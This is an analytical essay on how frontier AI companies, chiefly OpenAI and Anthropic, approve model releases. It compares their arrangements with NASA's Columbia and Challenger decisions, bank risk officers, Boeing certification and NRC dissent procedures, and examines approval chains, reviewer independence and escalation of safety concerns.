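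The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. When OpenAI and the attorney general signed the memorandum, the other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, also sat on the company's board, so most of the committee was overseeing a company it helped to direct. The memorandum required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but that director did not have to be a committee member. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

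The committee's information comes largely from the company. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive everything the board regularly receives, plus any other information the board gets about safety and security. That should prevent a repeat of the ChatGPT launch, but it does not give the committee separate evidence. The committee could get such evidence through another clause, which requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask the nonprofit to use this right to commission its own tests of a model before a release. By the earlier calculation, that could do more good than adding another committee.

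Parts of this chain are changing. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023. The company was therefore revising its rules for the most dangerous models while developing one that might fall under them. The memorandum limits how far a rewrite can go, because the committee's power to halt releases does not depend on the framework's thresholds.

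European law adds another body at OpenAI. Under the company's governance framework from May 2026, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework both to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. As with the paused training run, the decision alone does not show who caused it. Leadership could have reached it unprompted, accepted the advisory group's recommendation, or given way to a committee that would not approve the release. Only the last would show that the committee's formal right made a difference.

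### Anthropic's chain

Fewer people have to agree at Anthropic. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in its 2 December policy page update.

Under this policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Both appear to have to approve, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

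Anthropic's board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose.

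It makes sense to single out this argument because a company can use it to justify a release that it would otherwise consider too dangerous, and executives under commercial pressure may find it too convincing. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major" role, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls on its interpretation. The officer might therefore decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the board could also have the release justified in the report mainly by the strength of the safeguards, with only a brief mention of competitors. The board and the Trust see the report and the internal feedback afterwards and could object to an obvious evasion, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, but the model may already be in use by then.

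The timing of Risk Reports also limits the board's role. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each may cover several models. When the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. The policy also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions about individual models. But the requirement for board and Trust approval applies to Risk Reports, so neither body has a general right to approve each launch. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a process for reviewing internal-only models before they are deployed.

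The Trust gained some control over information in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers see almost the whole report, including material that Anthropic removes from the public version, and may publish their disagreements. They start from Anthropic's account of its own tests, so they are more likely to catch bad reasoning than missing data. They have 30 days to comment, and their review may end after the board and the Trust have considered the report, but Anthropic wants to move towards finishing it beforehand.

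Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version of the report omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that the omissions are important enough, so the company can avoid the review on the ground that they are minor only if all four agree. This makes the rule hard for an executive to evade. It resembles Sah and Stiglitz's rule that either reviewer is enough, except that one party's decision here triggers more scrutiny instead of approving a release. Anthropic could extend the same principle to marginal risk analysis by letting the board or the Trust decide on its own that a Risk Report needs its approval.

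OpenAI's committee can stop a release for any safety reason, whereas Anthropic's policy guarantees its board and Trust a say only if the company relies on a particular argument. Anthropic's board still has a board's ordinary power over executives, and it must approve changes to the policy, so the chief executive and the officer cannot rewrite the rules alone. The OpenAI episode in 2023 is a reason not to rely much on that ordinary power for a single launch, because using it may mean a confrontation with the whole company.

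### The Indian trial of GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models, including releases in Microsoft's products. Roose (2024), in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported a claim that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, before OpenAI had released the model and without the board's approval.

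The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who was repeating what others had told him. He said the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. It is therefore fairly well established that the test took place without the board's prior review, but the claim that the board then failed to act rests mainly on Kokotajlo's account.

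Formally, the trial needed joint approval, so the safety board's silence should have prevented it. But Microsoft had the model and the users, so its Bing team could start the trial without anyone else's help. This left the board with less than a veto, since it could act only after the trial had started, and only if it found out.

A team that routinely ran small experiments may not have thought of this one as a release, which would be less troubling than deliberate evasion. If so, the definition of a release was at fault, and a company can fix it by stating that trials need approval, however few people take part. The trial also seems to have done little harm in itself, so it is evidence more about authority than about danger.

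A clearer definition would still depend on people following it. Companies already use a stronger method to protect model weights. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased weights, and in 2024 Anthropic planned to require authorisation from more than one party. A company could build a similar lock into its release software, so that nobody could make a model available to users until the committee had entered its approval. Engineers would need a way around the lock in emergencies, and using it might become routine. A partner with its own copy of the model would need the same lock. Even so, bypassing the committee would require a deliberate act that leaves a record.

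### Whether more committees dilute responsibility

One objection to long approval chains is that nobody in them feels responsible. Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them to account for it. At OpenAI, the advisory group could reason that leadership makes the decision, leadership could rely on the advisory group's recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee could assume that both had been careful.

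Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because each may leave the work to the others. In the two-reviewer calculation, a single careful reviewer approves 30% of unsafe releases. If two reviewers each become less careful because the other exists, they do worse together than the single reviewer only when each approves more than about 55% of unsafe releases (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30). Moderate laziness would therefore not cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If the reviewers share the same data, the benefit is smaller to begin with, and a smaller decline in care would cancel it.

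Studies of aircraft carriers suggest that overlapping checks and a strict hierarchy need not make responsibility diffuse. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) similarly describes how decisions on carriers move to people with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

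On this view, responsibility becomes diffuse more because people's duties are vague than because there are many people. The sailor who sees a loose tool on the runway knows exactly whose job it is to stop the landing. The deck crew also stand in different places and see different things, so their checks are more like those of the independent reviewers in the calculation than those of executives who have all read the same summary.

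The reply is persuasive about how to arrange checks, but it applies only partly to AI companies. If a sailor stops a landing needlessly, the pilot can usually circle and try again within minutes, while needlessly stopping a model launch could cost weeks of revenue. Everyone can see a loose tool once someone points at it, but the evaluation lead in the nine-day example has a 10% suspicion that will take three weeks to test. Junior sailors may stop an operation, but their superiors still decide whether to fly at all. The carrier studies therefore support giving people with technical knowledge the power to interrupt a release, but provide much less support for letting them make the whole decision.

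An AI company could copy this part of the arrangement by letting the evaluation lead, who has the knowledge, stop the launch until a named executive had read the full memo and signed a decision to go ahead. The executive would then be responsible for restarting the launch, but might still do so within the hour.

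## Whether the overseers are independent

An evaluation lead with the power to stop a launch may never use it if the head of product decides on the lead's next promotion. Independence is the degree to which an oversight body's jobs, pay, budget and information do not depend on the people it checks. No internal reviewer is fully independent, because every one of them depends on the company for something. Five questions help to find out how much and on whom:

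1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who sets their pay?
3. Who controls their budget?
4. Where does their information come from?
5. To whom do they report?

Overseers are often independent in some respects but not in others. A safety team may report straight to the board but get all its test results from the product team. Even if the safety team reports honestly, the board then learns only about what the product team chose to measure. A reviewer whose job is secure may have no money to run a test. Pay can also make reviewers less independent without anyone applying pressure, since a reviewer who owns shares in the company gains from a successful launch.

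### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management according to the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the operating teams. At an AI company, these would be the engineers and product managers who build and launch a model, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk functions, whose specialists advise the operating teams and challenge their judgment. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their jobs and answers to the board.

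Internal audit is the most independent of these by design, but it usually works too slowly to affect a particular launch. Auditors might discover in June that a team skipped a test in March. Risk functions are involved early enough to affect a launch, but they often report to the same executives as the operating teams, so most disputes about independence concern them. The division also fails if the same people do two of the jobs. For example, a specialist team that builds a model's safeguards and then evaluates them is partly checking its own work.

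### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to the organisation and history of NASA, the US space agency, as to the physical cause.

The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam. About 82 seconds after launch, it broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing, making a hole in the wing's heat protection. During re-entry, hot gas got in through the hole and melted the structure inside.

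Foam had hit shuttles before. In October 2002, two flights earlier, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of the booster rockets. It was the first loss of foam from that spot that the shuttle programme did not classify as an in-flight anomaly, its more serious category. Managers agreed at the next flight readiness review that it was safe to keep flying. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked up the reasoning for that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

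The programme was also short of time. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for an important section of the International Space Station, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. By the end of 2002 the programme had used up its spare days and was planning holiday work and a third shift. Ham was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, about a month away. NASA's rules required that launch to wait if the foam proved to be a serious unresolved problem. She was therefore judging how serious the foam problem was while sharing responsibility for the schedule it could delay.

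On the second day of the flight, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw the strike, which was larger than any they had seen before. Their chair asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have tried to take. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the damage, later made two more requests through different managers. Two managers contacted the Defense Department without Ham's approval. When she found out, she asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None said they did, and she ended the effort without asking the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

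The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. They could not, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. The team carried on with a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam, and the managers concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight.

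NASA's safety staff, whose job was to challenge this kind of reasoning, attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings but mostly stayed silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed much of this silence to their dependence on the shuttle programme. The programme provided most of the money for the safety organisations that supported it, in effect buying safety services from them. One division chief represented the Johnson Space Center, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at different points, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The safety staff also could not do detailed analyses themselves, so they could either approve the programme's work without really checking it or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more.

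This does not explain everything. A headquarters safety manager did raise the possibility of military pictures with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. O'Connor worked outside the shuttle programme and had an independent reporting line, but he deferred to the shuttle managers instead of using that independence to get the pictures.

Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA worked out afterwards that it could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the means to clean their air. The board considered a rescue challenging but feasible. However, managers would have had to act on the earliest request for pictures and be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, the day Ham ended the effort to get pictures. Everything would also have had to go right in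 preparing Atlantis.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to take over the programme's technical requirements. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Only the new authority could grant waivers (exceptions to the requirements), decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Waivers were a large part of the problem. The programme listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

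### What NASA changed

NASA responded by creating an Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia to make its own technical assessments of any programme. Under a NASA planning document, the centre had a separate engineering chain of command, and the headquarters safety office was its main source of money. NASA also set up an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's management. According to a status report on SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed these changes concluded that they met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

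After about a year, a new head of NASA revised how the authority worked. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe a later system with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. In 2017, NASA began another review of whether it was meeting the board's intent, which covered the sources of funding among other topics (NASA, 2018).

Ralph Roe, one of the shuttle managers who had seen no need for military pictures, later led the new centre. He told Federal News Network that the best chance to prevent the accident had come a couple of flights earlier, when foam dented the booster. He said that he and his colleagues should have investigated then, and that an independent group could have looked at the problem with "a fresh set of eyes". Roe had an interest in the centre's reputation, but his account is more credible because it also reflects badly on his own earlier decisions.

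NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and lost none of them. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The shuttle's earlier record was two losses in 113 flights, and at that rate NASA would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 flights safely. NASA also made technical changes to the tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit.

### Risk officers at banks

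A single disaster cannot show how much independence matters in general. Banks provide better evidence because there are many of them, they faced the same crisis in 2007 and 2008, and their losses are easy to measure. Many have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees the risks the bank takes.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, using five measures that included whether the chief risk officer sat on the executive board. Among 74 large companies, those with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused heavy losses. In the crisis years they also had a smaller share of bad loans and less risk of large falls in their share price. The published version (2013) covers 1995 to 2010 and reports that a higher score was followed by lower tail risk (the risk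 of rare, very large losses) and higher returns on assets.

This score measures the officer's standing as well as their independence. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the reporting line separately in the 85 US banks with the necessary data. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland. The banks' shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The table compares banks with each reporting line to the rest of the sample, after adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics. Return on equity means profits over 2007 and 2008 as a share of the bank's equity at the end of 2006.

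| Chief risk officer reported to | Banks | Difference in share return | 95% confidence interval | Difference in return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | 7 | 24 points better | 7 to 41 points better | 9.5 points better |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points worse | 0 to 55 points worse | 17 points worse |

The intervals, calculated from the study's t-statistics, are very wide because so few banks had either arrangement. One or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference.

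All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, but a seat there made no significant difference to returns by itself, so seniority was not an adequate substitute for independence. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless it met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better, and in some of the tests they did worse. Directors who are independent of the executives can still share the investors' aims, and Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholder wealth, which encouraged risks that later turned out badly.

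The main difficulty with both studies is that cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. Suppose a bank's directors dislike risk, so they avoid mortgage securities and hire a respected risk officer who reports directly to them. The bank gets through the crisis fairly well, but it might have done just as well with a weak risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli address this by comparing each bank with itself in different years. If a bank has always been cautious, its caution cannot explain why its risk fell in the years when its score rose. They also allow for past risk to influence later controls, as when a bank strengthens its oversight after a bad year. Neither method fully accounts for a bank that changes its attitude, for example when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the risky assets at about the same time.

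Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines in 2006, so losses in the crisis could not have caused them. In one test they also adjusted for how each bank's shares did in the 1998 crisis, a rough indicator of long-standing caution. The differences became slightly larger (29 points better and 32 points worse, in a sample of 75 banks). But they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that changes a bank's reporting line without otherwise affecting its performance.

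Independent risk officers probably reduced losses somewhat, given that two different methods both indicate this and the mechanism is plausible. The effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a gap of about 50 percentage points in share returns is too large to attribute to one executive's reporting line.

### Boeing's certification staff

Independence is a harder problem in aviation, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that new airliners are safe, delegates much of the checking to engineers at the manufacturer. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the checking in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

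At Boeing, these engineers act for the FAA while Boeing pays them. Under an older system, the FAA appointed them and they reported directly to it. Under rules that the FAA issued in 2005 and Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to company managers. They had good information because they worked alongside the designers, but on most of the other questions they depended on Boeing.

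Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from one sensor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in 2020. It had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certification staff who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several certification staff knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the system, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. It found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

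Checks by people the company pays can still be useful. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became much safer over that time. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, so independence from the payroll was not enough to make checking reliable. The survey is better evidence of a problem with the arrangement than the crashes are, since it recorded pressure on many people before anyone knew how the aircraft would perform.

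Congress kept the system but changed some of the answers to the five questions. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the engineers whom companies select and provides for penalties against managers who interfere with their work, but Boeing still pays the engineers it selects. The reform accepts some dependence to keep the engineers' knowledge, while making it riskier for the company to exploit that dependence.

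### Whether independent overseers lose touch

Many engineers would object that an independent reviewer is too far from the work to understand it. NASA's experience partly supports them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency's system safety specialists were separated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. A team may also withhold information if it expects an overseer to overrule it, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests.

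Overseers can also be too close to what they oversee. The board worried that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who worked in the division that prepared shuttles for flight, would become too familiar with the work they were checking.

The board found organisations that seemed to have avoided both problems. In the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had never had a reactor accident, senior headquarters staff regularly moved into field positions to stay familiar with operations. The director served for at least eight years, long enough to become an expert and outlast pressure over any one schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Launches under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with reducing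 errors, but the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets and spent different amounts, so independence may not explain the whole gap.

The objection is therefore a good argument against isolating reviewers physically and technically, but a weak one against giving them separate pay and budgets. A reviewer can sit beside the engineers every day while someone else decides on the reviewer's salary and promotion. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the programme for money and still lacked the expertise to challenge it.

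Reviewers on rotation who expect to return to the product team next year may hesitate to offend their future boss. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the AI industry and outside auditing, in either direction. Strict rules like these would be hard to apply inside a company, where few people understand the newest models. Moving reviewers between different kinds of safety work, as the Navy does with its headquarters and field staff, avoids much of this conflict of interest.

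### The five questions at AI companies

AI companies' published policies say little about independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from other hazardous industries. On having a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could have a good audit team that its framework does not mention, or describe one that does little.

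Company leaders generally appoint and can dismiss the internal safety staff who review their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee. OpenAI's safety committee is more separate, though most of its members have also been directors of the company. Pay is a particular difficulty at frontier companies because employees often receive much of it in shares, so a safety reviewer may have a substantial personal stake in the company's next model.

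An AI safety team's budget includes computing power as well as money. Testing a large model properly can take a lot of computing power, and product teams want the same chips. A team that has to ask for computing time before each evaluation is in a similar position to the shuttle's safety staff, who could not afford their own analyses.

Information and budget are probably easier to fix than pay. A company could give its evaluation team a fixed share of computing power each year and direct access to every model from early in training, without changing anyone's contract. The team could then run its own tests before the product team sets a launch date. Its members would still own shares, and the chief executive might still be able to dismiss them.

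## Escalation: getting a concern to someone who can act

A safety team with secure jobs and its own computing power may find a fault that nobody else has noticed. Unless the team can stop the release itself, the finding then has to reach someone who can. Escalation means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more power to act on it. An organisation's escalation capacity is how reliably and quickly it gets a concern to a person who can act and must answer. It has six parts:

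- a channel, such as a chain of managers, a hotline or a named officer
- a trigger, the condition under which people should use the channel
- a recipient with the power to change the decision
- a deadline for the recipient's response
- a duty to answer the person who raised the concern
- a default, which is what happens if nobody answers in time

A company can set up a hotline in a week, but agreeing on what happens when a concern gets no response is much harder, because it may delay a launch. Without that agreement, a launch usually goes ahead if the person who receives the concern stays silent. A veto is less protective than joint approval for the same reason, since the launch goes ahead unless someone acts to stop it.

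### Escalation and whistleblowing

Escalation means raising a concern inside the organisation, whereas whistleblowing usually means taking it outside, to a regulator, a legislator or the press. But many laws that protect "whistleblowers" also cover an employee who only tells a manager.

When a launch is days away, raising a concern inside the company is usually faster. An executive can postpone the launch with one message, but a government office first has to understand the evidence and may have no power to intervene. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's frontier AI law, points out that the state office collecting incident reports lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

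The option of reporting outside the company still affects how internal reports are handled, because a manager who knows that an employee could go to the attorney general has a reason to reply. Reporting internally is not necessarily safe for the employee, though. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report anything probably tell their employer first, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside.

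### Four handovers

In the hypothetical launch, four managers stand between the evaluation lead and the executive who decides. Suppose each manager independently relays the concern with probability 0.8. It then reaches the executive with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A manager who relays four concerns out of five is not obviously negligent, yet the executive will probably not hear about this one.

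Suppose the lead also has a direct channel to the executive and uses it 30% of the time, whatever the managers do. The probability that both routes fail is about 0.59 × 0.7 = 0.41, so the concern arrives about 59% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the concern arrives |
|---|---|
| Four handovers at 0.8 each | 41% |
| Three handovers at 0.8 each | 51% |
| Four handovers at 0.8 each, plus a direct channel used 30% of the time | 59% |
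| Four handovers at 0.9 each | 66% |

With these numbers, a direct channel that the lead usually ignores helps more than removing a layer of management. Making every manager more reliable helps even more, but requires changing four people's habits.

The two routes may not be independent. Managers are most likely to drop concerns that look weak, and the lead may also hesitate to take those over everyone's heads. If the lead uses the direct channel in only 10% of the cases where the managers drop the concern, its total chance of getting through is 47%. But a lead who finds out that the concern has stalled can use the channel when it is needed, and using it in 60% of those cases would raise the total to 76%. A duty to answer therefore helps concerns get through as well as reassuring people, because without a reply the lead cannot tell whether someone is considering the concern or has forgotten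 it.

The concern also has to arrive on time and intact. If each of the four managers takes two days, it reaches the executive on the eighth day, one day before the launch. If each takes three, it arrives after the launch. Managers may also soften it. Suppose each manager who passes the concern on has a 90% chance of keeping both the 10% estimate and the need for a three-week test in the summary. The executive then receives the full concern only 27% of the time, or (0.8 × 0.9)⁴.

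Managers have good reasons to hold some concerns back. Staff at a large company may have hundreds of worries about a model, and an executive who received all of them would probably study none of them properly. Many concerns also have simple answers that a manager can give in five minutes. These are good reasons not to make the direct channel the normal route, but they apply less to a channel reserved for unresolved concerns about an imminent release, because those should be much rarer.

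### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, but rubber springs back more slowly when cold. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch.

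Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had seen the forecast and objected the day before. That evening they held a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, and with staff at the launch site. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which its boosters had flown. Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

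Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delaying the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without asking the engineers whether they agreed, the four managers in the room decided to recommend the launch and sent Marshall a signed statement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay.

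Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not report the contractor's objections to the officials above them in the launch chain. Arnold Aldrich managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore made the final decision to launch. Neither knew that the contractor had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody can verify that, but Hardy's remark suggests that NASA took a contractor's objection very seriously as long as the contractor stood by it.

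The engineers' objection reached Marshall within hours. The main thing missing was a trigger for sending it higher. Reinartz and Mulloy regarded the question as settled once Thiokol changed its position. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers largely followed NASA's rules and customs. If she is right, more conscientious managers might have done the same. A better remedy would have been a rule that when a contractor or safety team withdraws an objection shortly before a launch, the person deciding whether to launch must see both the objection and the withdrawal.

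In the handover calculation, a concern either arrives or gets lost. But at Thiokol, the engineers advised against launching and their managers passed on a recommendation to launch. A direct channel from the engineers to Moore would have avoided both that reversal and the silence at Marshall, if one of the engineers had been willing to use it that night.

### Differing professional opinions

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a procedure that lets its staff take an objection past their managers. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position on safety can file a written "differing professional opinion". A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people, and picks one of them from names the employee suggests. The panel investigates and writes a report, and the manager then makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a higher official. In a lighter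 procedure called non-concurrence, an employee who disagrees with a draft document attaches written reasons, and managers have to respond.

This would have given Thiokol's engineers much of what they lacked. A manager cannot withdraw an employee's opinion for them, and someone with authority has to answer it with reasons.

But the procedure is far too slow to resolve a concern raised the night before a launch. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand the stronger shaking these faults might cause. The NRC disagreed, and it rejected his appeal in September 2014, 14 months after he filed. The plant kept running throughout, so the default was to continue operating. The NRC may well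 have been right about the earthquakes, so the rejection does not mean that the procedure failed.

Staff seem to use the procedure rarely. Judging by its case number, Peck's opinion was only the second the NRC had registered in 2013, at an agency of nearly 4,000 people. Managers may settle most disagreements earlier, or staff may not trust the procedure. There is some evidence of distrust. In 2016, seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens, using a route open to anyone, to make power plants fix an electrical weakness. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisal and its chilling effect, some employees who had raised differing views believed that doing so had hurt their careers. These beliefs don't prove retaliation, but they probably discourage others from filing, however fair and well staffed the review panel is.

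### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic has a separate reporting process for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company gave staff a revised noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy in February 2026 and published it in March. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

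An informal question takes less courage than a formal report, and it suits someone who is unsure what the rules require. But the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy apply to reports. The company must investigate each one promptly, take corrective action if it is substantiated, and document the findings. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If someone asks informally and is reassured, the question may never appear in those updates, even if the reassurance was wrong.

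Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This safeguard is important because the officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains no similar guarantee for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk with the officer.

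Two other commitments make it easier to raise a concern. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so many people can notice a questionable claim. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses (agreements not to criticise the company) will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist.

AIWI notes in an analysis of Anthropic's published noncompliance policy that it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other company policies deal with other misconduct. This limit is the biggest gap. In the hypothetical launch, the company may have followed every step of its framework and still be about to release a faulty model. The evaluation lead would then have no breach to report and would have to use ordinary management channels. The Responsible Scaling Policy also sets no deadline for an investigation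 and does not require the company to answer the reporter or to delay a release until the result is known.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a much broader trigger. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in launch processes and new risks from a model's capabilities. The evaluation lead could clearly use the policy.

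How OpenAI handles a report depends on whether it counts as misconduct or as an AI safety concern:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Acknowledgement, normally within 2 business days | No stated deadline |
| Process | Investigation if the allegation is credible | Review with experts, explicitly not a formal investigation |
| Later response | Update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
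| Possible senior recipients | Audit committee of the board | Senior leadership, Safety Advisory Group, Safety and Security Committee |

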